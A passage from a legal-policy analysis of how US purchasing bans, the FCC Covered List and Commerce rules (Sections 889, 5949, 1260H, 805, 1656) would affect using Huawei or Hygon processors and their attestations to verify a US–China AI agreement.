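The Secretary would not need strong evidence of Hygon's ties to the government. Sugon and state-owned investors together hold nearly 45% of Hygon, which may or may not amount to government control. The 2026 proposal would tie "owned or controlled" to the rules for reviewing foreign investment, under which a dominant minority stake can count as control. The Secretary could also avoid the question of control by relying on "otherwise connected to", a standard that a company with large state shareholders would easily meet.

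Even after a finding against Hygon, a Hygon server would raise the same dispute as a Huawei server, because the ban on added companies covers only their telecommunications and video surveillance products and services. Hygon can currently point out that nobody has publicly made the finding. Both companies can also argue that the processor is not the kind of equipment the ban covers, but if the FAR Council's definition becomes final, that defense will largely disappear for purchases under the FAR.

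Hygon machines also need checking for other companies' parts. If a server with a Hygon processor depends on a Huawei network card, Part A would apply to an agency's purchase of the server because the card is Huawei telecommunications equipment and an essential component of the system. A supplier could fix that by changing the card, but it could do nothing about a finding against Hygon itself. The Secretary can make such a finding without a vote in Congress or a public comment period, so a single official's decision could remove the legal basis in the United States for a verification regime built on Hygon's processors.

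## Bans based on who made the chip or which list the company is on

Hardware that Section 889 does not cover can still be off limits to an agency, because most of the other purchasing rules do not depend on whether a processor counts as telecommunications equipment. Section 5949 depends on which company made the chips inside a product, and several other rules depend on whether the supplier is named in a government list or order. Most of these rules cover Huawei. Hygon's position is less certain, but the company is more exposed to them than its absence from Section 889 suggests.

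### Section 5949 and its three chipmakers

Congress passed Section 5949 in December 2022, and its ban begins on 23 December 2027. The law names three Chinese manufacturers: SMIC, a foundry that makes chips other companies design; CXMT, which makes working memory; and YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage. The main ban, which lawyers call Part A, forbids executive agencies to "procure or obtain" electronic products or services that include chips designed, produced or provided by any of these companies. Section 889 uses the same verbs, so here too it is unclear whether the ban covers gifts and loans.

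The FAR Council's proposed rule of 17 February 2026, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*, explains how agencies would apply the ban. Part A is stricter than Section 889 in one respect, because Section 5949 applies even if the banned chip is not an essential component. The proposed definition of a semiconductor includes even a single diode. A cheap SMIC chip that controls the power supply on a motherboard would bar the whole server.

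Section 5949 also has no exception for equipment that cannot route traffic or expose user data. The offline signing device was the most likely to qualify for that exception under Section 889, but Section 5949 would prohibit it if SMIC had made its microcontroller.

The brand on the product makes no difference to Part A, so an American server with a YMTC drive would breach it. An agency could rely on the root of trust in a Huawei server without breaching Section 5949 if the server were built entirely from Taiwanese and South Korean chips. Any neutral chip that American and Chinese engineers designed together would have to be made outside SMIC's factories, although China might well want it made there.

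The Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of Commerce can add companies. Before doing so, the Secretary must consult the Director of National Intelligence or the Director of the FBI, determine that the company is owned by, controlled by or "otherwise connected to" the government of China or another country of concern, and publish the determination in the Federal Register. Inside Government Contracts (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, reported in February that neither had added one.

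If either Secretary added Huawei or Hygon, it would no longer matter which foundry the company used, because the ban covers chips that an added company "produced or provided". The wording for added companies leaves out "designed", so a chip that another firm made and sold under a Huawei licence seems to fall outside the ban. The FAR Council's separate proposal on Section 889 might still treat that chip as Huawei's. This distinction might matter for a joint design project.

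When Congress passed Section 5949, lawyers were unsure whether it would also restrict what contractors use in their own business, as Part B of Section 889 does. According to the National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips* (2026), the proposed rule clarified this. Both proposed bans apply only to what the government acquires, so Section 5949 would not stop a cloud company with federal contracts from running SMIC chips for its other customers.

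But it could not use those chips to serve the agency, because a service that runs on covered chips is also covered. The FAR Council would exempt most commercial services, such as hotel rooms, but not information technology or telecommunications services. If an agency paid a Chinese data centre to run a safety test on SMIC-made processors, Part A would probably forbid the contract even though the agency would receive no hardware.

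### Who makes Huawei's and Hygon's chips

The evidence of chips from banned makers is strongest for Huawei's AI accelerators. Epoch AI believes that the Ascend 950 depends on SMIC and that some versions use CXMT memory, but it bases this on a judgement about Huawei's supply chain, not an inspection of finished cards. Because a single SMIC die is enough to trigger the ban, an agency would be unwise to buy any Ascend 950 after the ban begins without proof that it contains none.

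The older Ascend 910C is harder to classify. Epoch AI cites a teardown of a card with Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory. That card would fall outside Section 5949 unless some minor part was covered. But a teardown examines only a few units, and Huawei can use more than one supplier for the same model.

Huawei's new Kunpeng 950 server processor probably contains logic made by SMIC, though this is an inference. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 after the United States tightened its export rules, and SMIC is the obvious Chinese foundry for an advanced server chip.

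Hygon's manufacturer is the least certain. Hygon designs processors and pays other companies to make them, and the US export restrictions on it again make SMIC a likely manufacturer. This inference is weaker evidence than a teardown or a statement from the company, so a lawyer should not treat it as established. An agency planning a purchase for 2028 would still be sensible to assume that SMIC makes the chips until someone shows otherwise.

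Memory is an easier problem in an ordinary server than in an AI accelerator. A server's working memory and drives usually come as separate modules, so a buyer can specify Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron and avoid CXMT and YMTC. An accelerator's fast memory is sealed in the same package as the processor, so the buyer could not replace it if Huawei used CXMT memory there.

The proposed rule would leave most of the checking to the seller. As under Section 889, a bidder would have to make a "reasonable inquiry", in this case into whose chips its products contain, and certify that none is covered. The law firm Wiley writes in *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* (2026) that the bidder could rely in good faith on a supplier's certificate. The Council considered asking for hardware bills of materials, which list a product's parts, but decided against it.

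This arrangement should work tolerably well for a laptop maker with cooperative suppliers, but it works badly for a Huawei server. Huawei has commercial and political reasons not to say who makes its chips, and news reports would give a bidder reason to doubt a certificate stating that SMIC was not involved. The bidder couldn't simply rely on that certificate, so in practice few resellers would sign.

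An agency could instead open some of the chips and examine them, which would often reveal who made the silicon. A verification project might have to do this anyway, since experts would want to check samples for hidden circuits before trusting the attestations. But the examination destroys the samples and provides little evidence about the unopened chips.

### The same server in November 2027 and January 2028

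The FAR Council took comments on its proposal until 20 April 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed. In September 2026, *FAR Overhaul* listed purchasing bans on TikTok, Kaspersky and certain Chinese drones but still left out Section 5949. Because Congress set the start date, JD Supra's *Proposed FAR Rule on Semiconductors* (2026) advises contractors to expect the ban on 23 December 2027 and not to wait for the final text.

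If the rule is late, the ban could still begin without covering ordinary commercial servers. Section 5949 does not mention commercial products, and the FAR Council interprets such a statute as not applying to their purchase until the Council makes a written determination, which it intends to do. An agency's lawyers might be reluctant to rely on that interpretation, because Congress addressed the ban directly to the heads of agencies.

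To see how the dates work, suppose an Energy Department laboratory wants a Hygon server so it can study the server's attestations. This example assumes that SMIC made the processor, the server contains no Huawei parts, no other order or finding covers Hygon, and the final rule matches the proposal.

If the laboratory orders and receives the server in November 2027, Section 5949 does not prohibit the purchase. The laboratory can keep using the server after 23 December because agencies do not have to remove existing equipment. It can also buy replacement components, spare parts and support for that server throughout its life, even if the parts contain SMIC chips. Support is particularly important for a TEE because researchers regularly find flaws in these systems, and a processor that no longer receives firmware fixes soon stops providing good evidence.

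If the laboratory orders the same server model in January 2028, Part A forbids the purchase. The proposed rule applies even to micro-purchases, which Inside Government Contracts describes as those under $15,000.

A proposed exception for commercial products with no alternative source might give the laboratory one more year, until 23 December 2028. The exception would not apply if the laboratory describes its need as a server with a TEE, because Intel and AMD both offer suitable processors. It might apply if the laboratory describes its need as a server whose attestations China will accept, because perhaps only Chinese processors will do, and SMIC may make all of them. The second description is more accurate for a verification project, but a contracting officer could easily prefer the first. Inside Government Contracts points out that the proposal does not explain who decides or how. Without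 the exception, the laboratory would need a waiver.

The rule is less clear for a server ordered in November that arrives in January. The FAR Council's explanation says that existing equipment "acquired" before the deadline is protected, but one passage of the proposed regulation protects equipment "provided to the Government" before it. A server still on a ship on 23 December has arguably been acquired but has not been provided. The ban also covers obtaining equipment, which may include taking delivery. It would be safer for the laboratory to have the server delivered before the deadline.

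None of this would let a verification regime expand. The exception for existing equipment covers spare parts, and a second server would not ordinarily count as a spare part for the first. A regime that started with ten Hygon machines in 2027 could maintain them, but it would need another legal basis to install ninety more in 2028. An agency could lawfully buy a stockpile before the deadline, but that would commit the regime to hardware that researchers would have years to attack.

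Contractors who discovered covered chips in a product supplied under a contract from 23 December 2027 would also have to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours, even if an exception applied. Congress allowed up to 60 days for reports about critical systems, but the FAR Council chose the shorter period because of the security risk.

### When an American product works with a Chinese one

Part B of Section 5949 goes further than Part A, but only for "critical systems". An agency may not procure or obtain an electronic product for such a system if that product uses another electronic product containing a covered chip. The FAR Council gives the example of a ground control station for a drone. Even if the station contains no Chinese chips, the agency cannot buy it for a critical system if the drone has an SMIC chip. The Council's other example is a control panel that enables an internet-connected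 device.

Critical systems are mainly national security systems, which are government information systems that involve intelligence, cryptology related to national security, military command or weapons, or that are critical to military or intelligence missions. Payroll and similar office systems do not count. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which assesses supply chain risks, can identify further critical systems. Checking whether another state is keeping an agreement would often be an intelligence activity. A system that an intelligence agency used to collect attestations could therefore easily qualify, but one run by civilian inspectors at the State Department might not.

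Suppose that in 2028 a US intelligence agency buys an American-made console for an official in Washington. The console sends random numbers to Huawei processors in Guizhou, China, and checks the signed replies. If the console "uses" the Huawei processors, Part B forbids the purchase, even though the agency buys nothing Chinese.

The console seems to fall outside Part B because the two official examples both involve control. A ground station flies the drone, while the console sends a random number to a processor and checks the response, which any computer could do with the vendor's public key. There is still a reasonable argument that Part B covers the console, since it has no purpose without the processors and each number it sends makes one of them do something.

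The case would be harder if the console could also start, stop or reconfigure the Chinese machines, because it would look much more like a ground station. A cautious agency could avoid most of the problem by running the checking software on computers it owned before the deadline. It could also put any controls for the Chinese machines on separate equipment, though that equipment would raise the same question if the agency bought it for a critical system.

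### The 1260H list and defense contracts

Section 1260H of the 2021 defense act requires the Defense Department to publish a list of Chinese military companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The department must update the list every year through 2030 (Morrison Foerster, *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List*, 2026). Section 1260H only requires publication (DLA Piper, 2026). The purchasing restrictions come from other statutes, mainly Section 805 of the 2024 defense act.

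The current list dates from 10 June 2026. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) includes Huawei because it is affiliated with China's industry ministry and, indirectly, with the body that oversees state-owned companies. It also includes Sugon, Hygon's largest shareholder, because Sugon is indirectly affiliated with the same two bodies and with the People's Liberation Army. The notice does not name Hygon. The department also filed a Chinese-language version, which is worth searching for Hygon.

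| Company | Role | Named in Section 889 | Named in Section 5949 | On the 1260H list of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Designs Kunpeng and Ascend processors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hygon | Designs server processors | No | No | No |
| Sugon | Makes servers; Hygon's largest shareholder | No | No | Yes |
| SMIC | Makes processors for other companies | No | Yes | Yes |
| CXMT | Makes working memory | No | Yes | Yes |
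| YMTC | Makes flash memory | No | Yes | Yes |

The department had announced a new list on 13 February 2026 and then withdrawn it, without an official explanation according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* (2026). DLA Piper describes the June version as almost identical to the February one. Takshashila counted 154 firms on the February list, and The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* counted 188 on the June list. The counts may differ because they treat subsidiaries differently.

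The withdrawal left the January 2025 list in place for another four months, and the ten removals in the June notice are relative to that list. Companies added in June had less than three weeks before Section 805 took effect. The withdrawal made no lasting difference to Huawei, which was already on the January 2025 list.

Since 30 June 2026, Section 805 has barred the Defense Department from awarding, renewing or extending a contract with a company on the list, or with an entity that such a company controls. The Next Web reports that a ban on indirect contracting takes effect a year later. Section 805 will therefore prevent the department from buying a Huawei server through an unlisted reseller only from 30 June 2027. It applies only to the Defense Department, so it would not stop the State or Energy Department from buying the same server.

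The Defense Department, which now uses the name Department of War, implements the direct ban through *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, an instruction to its contracting officers. Contracts awarded before 30 June 2026 are exempt, even if the department later extends them. Like Section 889, the instruction also exempts services that connect to someone else's network.

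The exemption for components is more useful for verification. If an unlisted company builds a server around a Hygon or Huawei processor, the processor is a component of what the department buys, and the direct ban does not apply to it. The exemption does not cover a complete Huawei server. A project that wanted Chinese-rooted hardware could therefore reduce its legal problems under Section 805 by buying servers from an unlisted manufacturer. Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, would not qualify because it is also on the list.

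Section 805 also exempts authorized intelligence activities. If the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, monitored an AI agreement as part of its intelligence work, Section 805 would not stop it from contracting with Huawei, but Section 889 might.

Hygon could be banned even though it is not on the 1260H list. The Department of War defines a "Chinese military company" to include affiliates of companies on the 1260H list and Chinese firms on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which includes Hygon. However, the direct ban covers only Chinese military companies "operating in the United States", and it is not obvious that Hygon operates there. Hygon could also argue that the definition serves six different statutes, and that the part about the Entity List was not written with Section 805 in mind.

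The other half of the ban is more likely to cover Hygon. It applies to any entity "subject to the control of a Chinese military company", whether or not that entity operates in the United States. Sugon is on the list and holds a minority stake in Hygon. That stake might count as control because the instruction uses the definition in the foreign investment rules. Whether it does depends on facts such as voting rights and board seats. A contracting officer is unlikely to investigate those facts for one server and would probably decline to sign.

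American firms on a verification project should also check who else their lobbyists represent. Since 30 June 2026, the department may not award a contract to a company that has hired a lobbyist who also works for a company on the 1260H list. A contractor could be banned under this rule without using any Chinese hardware, though it has a defense if it made reasonable inquiries and found that its lobbyists had no such clients.

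### Orders that exclude a particular supplier

The executive branch can also exclude a supplier by order, without waiting for Congress to name it. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act gives this power to three officials, and *FAR Overhaul* sets out which systems each can cover:

- The Secretary of Homeland Security can issue orders for civilian agencies.
- The Secretary of Defense can issue them for the Defense Department and for national security systems, except those that handle the most sensitive intelligence.
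- The Director of National Intelligence can issue them for the intelligence agencies and for systems that handle the most sensitive intelligence.

The State Department would therefore normally follow orders from Homeland Security. If its verification system counted as a national security system, the department would also have to follow the Defense Secretary's orders. Negotiators may not know which orders apply until they have decided who will run the system and how secret its contents will be.

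Since a FASCSA order can cover computers, the argument about telecommunications equipment would not work against one. An order can also require agencies to remove equipment they already have, which neither Section 889 nor Section 5949 does. Section 5949 would not affect the Hygon server that the laboratory received in November 2027, but a FASCSA order in 2029 could still force the laboratory to remove it.

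The officials have published few orders under this power. The first appears to have been the Director of National Intelligence's 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss software company, and it has no bearing on Huawei or Hygon. The government normally publishes orders in SAM, its contractor database, but *FAR Overhaul* also provides for orders that do not appear there. An agency considering Chinese processors would need to search SAM and ask its own security officials about unpublished orders.

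The Defense Department has a separate power to exclude suppliers from purchases for national security systems. The Secretary of Defense or the head of a military service can use it after senior officials find a significant supply chain risk. The Secretary or service head must decide in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify congressional committees.

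The Department of War allows the official to withhold the reasons if disclosing them would be more dangerous than withholding them. When that happens, the supplier cannot challenge the exclusion through a bid protest or in federal court. American diplomats could therefore agree to use a Hygon processor and learn afterwards that the department had excluded Hygon from the relevant purchases for classified reasons. They would then have to tell China that the agreed hardware was unacceptable, possibly without being able to say why. It would be prudent to ask the department about Hygon before agreeing to use its hardware.

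### Nuclear deterrence and homeland defense

Section 1656 of the 2018 defense act is older and much narrower than Section 889. It bars the Defense Department from buying equipment, systems or services for two missions if Huawei or ZTE telecommunications equipment is a substantial or essential component of them, or critical technology in them. The first mission is nuclear deterrence, including nuclear command and control, attack warning systems and continuity of government. The second is homeland defense, including ballistic missile defense.

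The Secretary of Defense can extend the Section 1656 ban to telecommunications equipment from other companies that the Secretary reasonably believes to have ties to the Chinese or Russian government. Section 1656 does not require the Secretary to consult the Director of National Intelligence or the FBI, as Section 889 does. The Secretary alone could therefore decide that Section 1656 covers Hygon.

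This ban also concerns telecommunications equipment, so the dispute over whether a secure processor qualifies applies here too. But the department's rules for Section 1656 have no exception for equipment that cannot route traffic or expose user data. If the offline signing device counted as telecommunications equipment, using it could be allowed under Section 889's exception and still violate Section 1656.

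Most AI verification would not involve these missions. A server that checks the size of a commercial training run plays no part in missile warning, even if the Defense Department owns it. Verification would overlap with these missions if the two states made an agreement about AI in nuclear command systems, such as a promise to keep AI out of launch decisions, and tried to verify it with processors attached to them. Neither military would want the other's hardware near its nuclear command systems, so Section 1656 would probably be one of the smaller obstacles.

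## The FCC Covered List: bringing the hardware into the United States

The purchasing bans bind agencies and the companies that contract with them. For anyone else, such as a private laboratory, an AI company or a Chinese inspection team, permission to bring a Huawei or Hygon server into the United States depends largely on the FCC. The FCC approves electronic devices before they go on sale, originally to stop them interfering with radio signals. Since November 2022 it has also refused to approve new equipment on its Covered List. Huawei is on the list and Hygon is not. Huawei's entry covers only telecommunications equipment, so how to classify a secure processor is again in dispute, in a slightly different form.

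### Who decides what goes on the list

Congress created the list in the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019*, which became law in March 2020. The FCC publishes the list but has very little say in what it contains. Under the Act, it must list communications equipment if, and only if, the equipment can do certain harmful things and one of four sources has determined that it poses an unacceptable risk to national security or to Americans' safety. The sources are:

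- an interagency body in the executive branch with national security expertise, such as the Federal Acquisition Security Council;
- the Commerce Department, acting under Executive Order 13873;
- Congress itself, through the definition of covered equipment in Section 889;
- a national security agency, meaning the Department of Homeland Security, the Defense Department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency or the FBI.

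If a source reverses its determination, the FCC must remove the equipment, unless another determination also supports the listing. The FCC can't add equipment on its own judgement. In 2026 a commenter, Chris McGuire, asked it to add the chipmakers that Congress named in Section 5949, including SMIC. The FCC replied in its July order, *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), that it had no authority to do so. Huawei's entry comes from Section 889, so American negotiators who wanted its equipment off the list would have to persuade Congress rather than the FCC.

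Equipment meets the Act's capability test if it can route or redirect user data traffic, permit visibility into user data, cause a remote disruption of a broadband provider's network, or "otherwise" pose an unacceptable risk. An offline signing device could probably use Section 889's exception for equipment that neither routes nor reveals data, which looked like the most promising way to avoid that section's restrictions. The Act's last alternative means that the same argument would not work here. The FCC gave the example of a compromised encryption chip, which is very similar to a secure processor. Such a chip might neither route nor reveal data but still carry hidden logic that lies dormant for years.

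### From the list to the border

A listing has practical force because almost every electronic product needs FCC authorization. According to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), the requirement applies to virtually all products that emit radio-frequency energy, intentionally or not. Lacking a radio doesn't exempt a server from the FCC's rules, because its circuits still emit radio-frequency energy as they switch on and off billions of times a second.

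Equipment can be authorized in two ways. Under certification, the applicant sends test data to a private certification body, which reviews it. Under the Supplier's Declaration of Conformity, the manufacturer or importer declares that the product complies, without filing an application. Ordinary computers are generally authorized by declaration.

Equipment on the Covered List cannot use either authorization route, and the FCC has also withdrawn, for this equipment, the exemptions that let some products skip authorization. Without an authorization, nobody may ordinarily import or market the equipment, and marketing includes selling, leasing and advertising. Communications equipment that is not covered must still go through certification if a listed company produced it.

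Borrowing the machine would not solve the problem. The Communications Act forbids using non-compliant devices as well as selling them, and the FCC remarked in July 2026 that someone who borrows and uses an unauthorized device could be liable without owning it. The rule for a lent server is therefore clearer here than under Section 889, where it depends on what "obtain" means.

### When Huawei made only part of the device

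The FCC has twice widened the ban to deal with products that a listed company made only in part. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2025), which the FCC adopted in October 2025 and which took effect on 26 December, bars any device containing a covered modular transmitter, a self-contained radio unit that manufacturers build into other products. The FCC would now refuse to authorize an American-made machine that contains a Huawei cellular module.

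In the 2025 order, the FCC declined to fully define when a company has "produced" a device, but it said that a company probably counts as a producer if it had substantial responsibility for, or control over, any major stage of the device's creation. In the FCC's example, Huawei has generally produced a device if it designed, manufactured, assembled or developed it. Relabeling a device doesn't change who produced it, and a device can have more than one producer.

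American and Chinese engineers might design a neutral chip together. If Huawei led a major part of the design, the FCC could treat the chip as Huawei's even if an American company was equally responsible for it. That seems less likely if Huawei only licensed one small block of circuitry to the project, because the FCC looks at all the circumstances. The FAR Council's proposed definition, which expressly mentions licensed intellectual property, is stricter on this point.

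The July 2026 order goes further and covers "logic-bearing hardware components", defined as any physical component that uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second. That includes practically every modern chip, but not a plain battery cell, a resistor or a metal case. The FCC discussed trusted platform modules, which are small chips that store keys and sign measurements, and said that some components can "serve as, or materially affect, the root of trust". The FCC is concerned about these chips because the rest of the machine relies on them, and a verification regime would want them for the same reason.

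The FCC refuses authorization to a device with such a component only if it would refuse the same device made entirely by the listed company. An American router with a Huawei signing chip is barred because a Huawei router would be. Whether an American server with a Huawei accelerator card is barred depends on whether a complete Huawei server would be. The order does not cover software or firmware, devices that were already authorized, or applications that were pending when it took effect.

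The component rule took effect on 13 October 2026, and the FCC used it within ten days. *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the agency had blocked a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. HiSilicon also designs Huawei's Kunpeng and Ascend processors, so an importer could hardly argue that those processors come from a different company.

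### Is a server with no radio covered?

Huawei's entry on the list, as published by the FCC on 12 June 2026, covers "telecommunications equipment produced or provided by Huawei Technologies Company". The wording follows Section 889, which also leaves the phrase undefined. But unlike Section 889, the Act that created the list restricts it to communications equipment. Congress defined that as equipment "essential to the provision of advanced communications service", which in practice means broadband.

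An accelerator card running a safety test is not essential to providing broadband. The FCC also stressed in July 2026 that its component rule applies only to parts of communications equipment that needs authorization. A bare Huawei card is therefore probably not covered. The FAR Council's plan to define telecommunications equipment much more broadly would not by itself change this, because even if that definition became the accepted reading of Section 889, the card would still have to be communications equipment under the Act behind the Covered List.

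A complete server is a harder case. Phone companies also use ordinary servers, and the FCC authorizes models of equipment rather than particular installations, so it can't approve a Huawei server for a laboratory in Virginia and refuse the identical machine to a phone company. Huawei's entry, unlike Hikvision's, doesn't depend on the buyer's purpose. The FCC also describes its reading of "covered equipment" as "broad and inclusive", and it would probably treat a general-purpose server that Huawei also sells to phone companies as covered. A court might disagree, since "essential" is a strict requirement, and Huawei would have a better case for a machine that it built only for AI.

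A private certification body would make the first decision, because Huawei can't declare its own communications equipment compliant. The applicant would have to sign a statement that the server is not covered, and if the statement were false, the FCC could revoke the authorization through a faster procedure. Few certification bodies would want to decide whether a server is covered for the sake of a single customer. A verification project should first ask FCC staff, who advise applicants and certification bodies on how the list applies.

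### Hygon, and categories that ignore the producer

Neither Hygon nor its largest shareholder, Sugon, appears on the June 2026 list. The FCC reads each listed name as including subsidiaries and affiliates, but nothing suggests that Hygon is an affiliate of a listed company. Hygon's place on the Entity List does not count as one of the four determinations, because Commerce did not act under Executive Order 13873. The FCC therefore treats Hygon as an ordinary foreign manufacturer, and someone could seek authorization for its servers through the usual process.

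Any of the national security agencies could change that by making a specific determination about Hygon's equipment. If the equipment met the Act's other conditions, the FCC would have to list it, and the component rule would then apply to Hygon's processors inside other companies' products. The FCC noted in July 2026 that it would also stop authorizing devices that contain SMIC's chips if a qualifying source made a determination about SMIC's communications equipment. That could affect Huawei's and Hygon's servers, as well as many products with no other connection to China.

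The table shows the likely status of new models, excluding equipment for the federal government. The entries on servers and cards are judgements, because the FCC has not ruled on them.

| Hardware | Can it get FCC authorization? |
|---|---|
| Huawei network switch | No |
| Huawei server without a radio | Probably not, if phone companies also use the model |
| Huawei accelerator card, sold alone | Probably |
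| American router with a Huawei signing chip | No, since 13 October 2026 |
| American server with a Huawei accelerator card | Same answer as for a Huawei server |
| Hygon server without listed companies' parts | Yes |

A Hygon server could also become covered without any finding about Hygon. Since December 2025, the FCC has added whole categories of foreign-made equipment, starting with drones and then routers in March 2026. In July, it added mobile robots and connected power inverters, according to an FCC fact sheet. Each time, an interagency body had found that the products posed a risk whichever foreign country they came from. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes these listings as formally neutral between countries but widely understood to target China.

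The FCC could therefore legally add foreign-made servers to the Covered List if an interagency body found that they met the Act's conditions. The listing would also cover servers that American brands build in Taiwan or Mexico, which is a good reason to doubt that the government would want it.

Producers can seek a conditional approval for products covered by the category listings. A producer asks the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security to find that its product does not pose the risk, and if the department does so, the FCC exempts the product from the list. For robots, only the Department of War can make this finding. Each approval covers particular products and expires. The one for Netgear's home routers runs from 14 April 2026 to 1 October 2027.

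This kind of approval is available only for the category listings, and Huawei's entry has no equivalent. For hardware in those categories, it seems well suited to verification, since it would let the government admit one inspected machine for a limited time. But according to *Covered List Roundup*, applicants must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. China would be unlikely to agree to that, since it would want its own processors in a regime precisely because it controls how they are made.

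### Equipment that is already in the country

The 2022 rules stopped new authorizations but did not revoke existing ones, so sellers could still import Huawei models that the FCC had already approved. On 26 June 2026, the FCC's Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology (2026) issued a notice barring further import and marketing of covered equipment that the FCC had listed in 2024 or earlier and authorized before the 2022 rules. The ban was to take effect ten days after the notice appeared in the Federal Register. Huawei was listed in March 2021, so the ban applies to all its covered equipment authorized before the 2022 rules. It adds no restriction on the Kunpeng 950, which is too new to have been authorized by then.

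The FCC allows owners to keep using equipment they bought legally, as long as its authorization still stands. FCC rules would therefore allow an American data centre that lawfully bought a Huawei server in 2021 to offer it for a verification trial. If the server is covered, however, the data centre could not sell it to a laboratory, because the marketing rules also apply to resale.

Keeping such a machine useful would be difficult. Hytera asked for an exception for spare parts, updates and replacements, but the FCC refused because it thought allowing replacements would defeat the ban's purpose. The FAR Council's proposal on Section 5949 is much more permissive about spare parts.

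The FCC's rules may also block firmware updates. In 2025 the FCC clarified that nobody may modify covered equipment under an old authorization, even through minor changes that normally need no new approval. Security updates can count as such changes. To avoid blocking them for drones and routers, the FCC waived the rule for those products' software and firmware until 2029, but it did not do the same for Huawei's equipment. A company might therefore be allowed to run an old, covered Huawei server but not to install Huawei's fix for a flaw in its TEE. In July 2026 the FCC proposed allowing basic updates even for covered equipment, which would largely remove this problem.

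The June ban would also apply to Hikvision or Dahua cameras at an inspection site, because the FCC interprets "national security" purposes to include foreign relations.

### Equipment for the federal government and for testing

Most of these restrictions do not apply when the buyer is a federal agency. The Communications Act exempts devices sold to the US government and its agencies from the FCC's marketing rules, and the FCC confirmed in June 2026 that the exemption applies to the new ban. In its July fact sheet on robots and inverters, the FCC likewise said that those listings do not affect federal purchases or use. The Covered List therefore would not stop the Energy Department from buying a Huawei server for one of its laboratories, though Section 889 might.

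The June notice also does not affect imports that meet certain conditions in the FCC's import rules. One condition covers devices for the exclusive use of the US government, and another allows limited quantities for testing and evaluation.

The word "exclusive" could cause problems. An agency that imports a server and runs it in its own building clearly qualifies. A server that a contractor owns and also uses for other customers probably does not. A machine that Chinese inspectors bring to an American data centre seems even less likely to qualify, because its user would be the Chinese government, or both governments together. The United States could try to fix this by having an agency import the machine and keep control of it. That arrangement would best satisfy the FCC's rules, but it would also be the most exposed to Section 889's purchasing ban, because the agency might then have "obtained"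 the machine.

A university or company wanting to study a Huawei TEE would have to rely on the testing condition. The FCC wrote this condition mainly for businesses that are developing a product or deciding whether to sell one. A laboratory building a verification system could perhaps say that it is developing a product, but a laboratory that only attacks the TEE to look for flaws fits the condition less well.

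It is also unclear whether the testing condition applies to new models. The June notice preserves it for older equipment that has an authorization. But the FCC says its 2022 rules prohibit importing or marketing covered equipment that never had one, and that such equipment cannot use the exemptions from authorization. A private laboratory that wants a Kunpeng 950 server should get a written answer from the FCC before ordering it. Hygon's servers do not have this problem for now.

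Importing equipment for testing may also become harder. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to restrict some of the import conditions for covered equipment. It also asked whether to extend the component ban to every part that a listed company makes, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Comments were due on 8 September. American researchers who plan to examine Huawei's processors in the United States have some reason to import them before the FCC decides.

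### The court challenge to the 2025 order

On 3 December 2025, Hikvision asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the 2025 order in *Hikvision USA v. FCC*. It mainly argues that the FCC may not restrict authorizations it has already granted. Congress told the FCC in the Secure Equipment Act of 2021 to stop approving covered equipment, and several of the listed companies argue that the Act also prevents it from revisiting old approvals. The FCC replies that the Communications Act already let it regulate the import and sale of devices in the public interest, which includes national security.

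The judges heard the case in the autumn of 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Wary Of Hikvision Appeal Over FCC Device Denials* reported that they did not seem persuaded by Hikvision, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. In April 2024, the same court had upheld most of the 2022 rules and rejected only the FCC's definition of "critical infrastructure", which it called "unjustifiably broad".

A win for Hikvision on this point would probably undo the June 2026 ban, because the two offices relied on the procedure that the 2025 order created. Sellers could import older Huawei models again. New models would remain barred, since Congress required the FCC to stop authorizing covered equipment.

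The July 2026 component rule looks more open to legal challenge, although Hikvision's case is not about that order. When the FCC banned modular transmitters in 2025, it defended the ban by pointing out that it applied only to parts that were already covered equipment themselves. It can't say that about every Huawei chip. For the component rule, it relies on its general powers under the Communications Act and on its technical judgement that a device with a Huawei chip is about as risky as a Huawei device. A challenger could answer that this judgement is a national security determination, which Congress left to the four sources. If a court agreed, an American company could again seek authorization for communications equipment containing a Huawei security chip, as long as the chip itself was not covered equipment.

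## Commerce Department rules on dealing with Huawei and Hygon

FCC authorization would let a private laboratory import a Hygon server, but the Commerce Department could still block the import under its own rules, and it also controls what the laboratory may send back to Hygon. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers both the ICTS rules, which cover foreign technology coming into the United States, and the export rules, which cover American technology going out. Even specialists mix them up. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, for example, a summary of Commerce's July 2026 plans by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a planned ICTS rule on large connected vehicles as an export control.

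Commerce does not appear to have banned Chinese servers under its information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules, so an American company may buy one unless Commerce objects. But the same company needs a licence under the export rules to send almost anything to Huawei or Hygon.

### How Commerce can block a transaction

President Trump created the information and communications technology and services (ICTS) power on 15 May 2019 with Executive Order 13873, which declared a national emergency over technology from "foreign adversaries". The declaration gave the president authority under the 1977 International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the order delegated that authority to the Secretary of Commerce. The emergency lapses unless the president renews it each year. Commerce last revised the ICTS procedures broadly in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology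 and Services Supply Chain*, a Federal Register rule that took effect on 4 February 2025.

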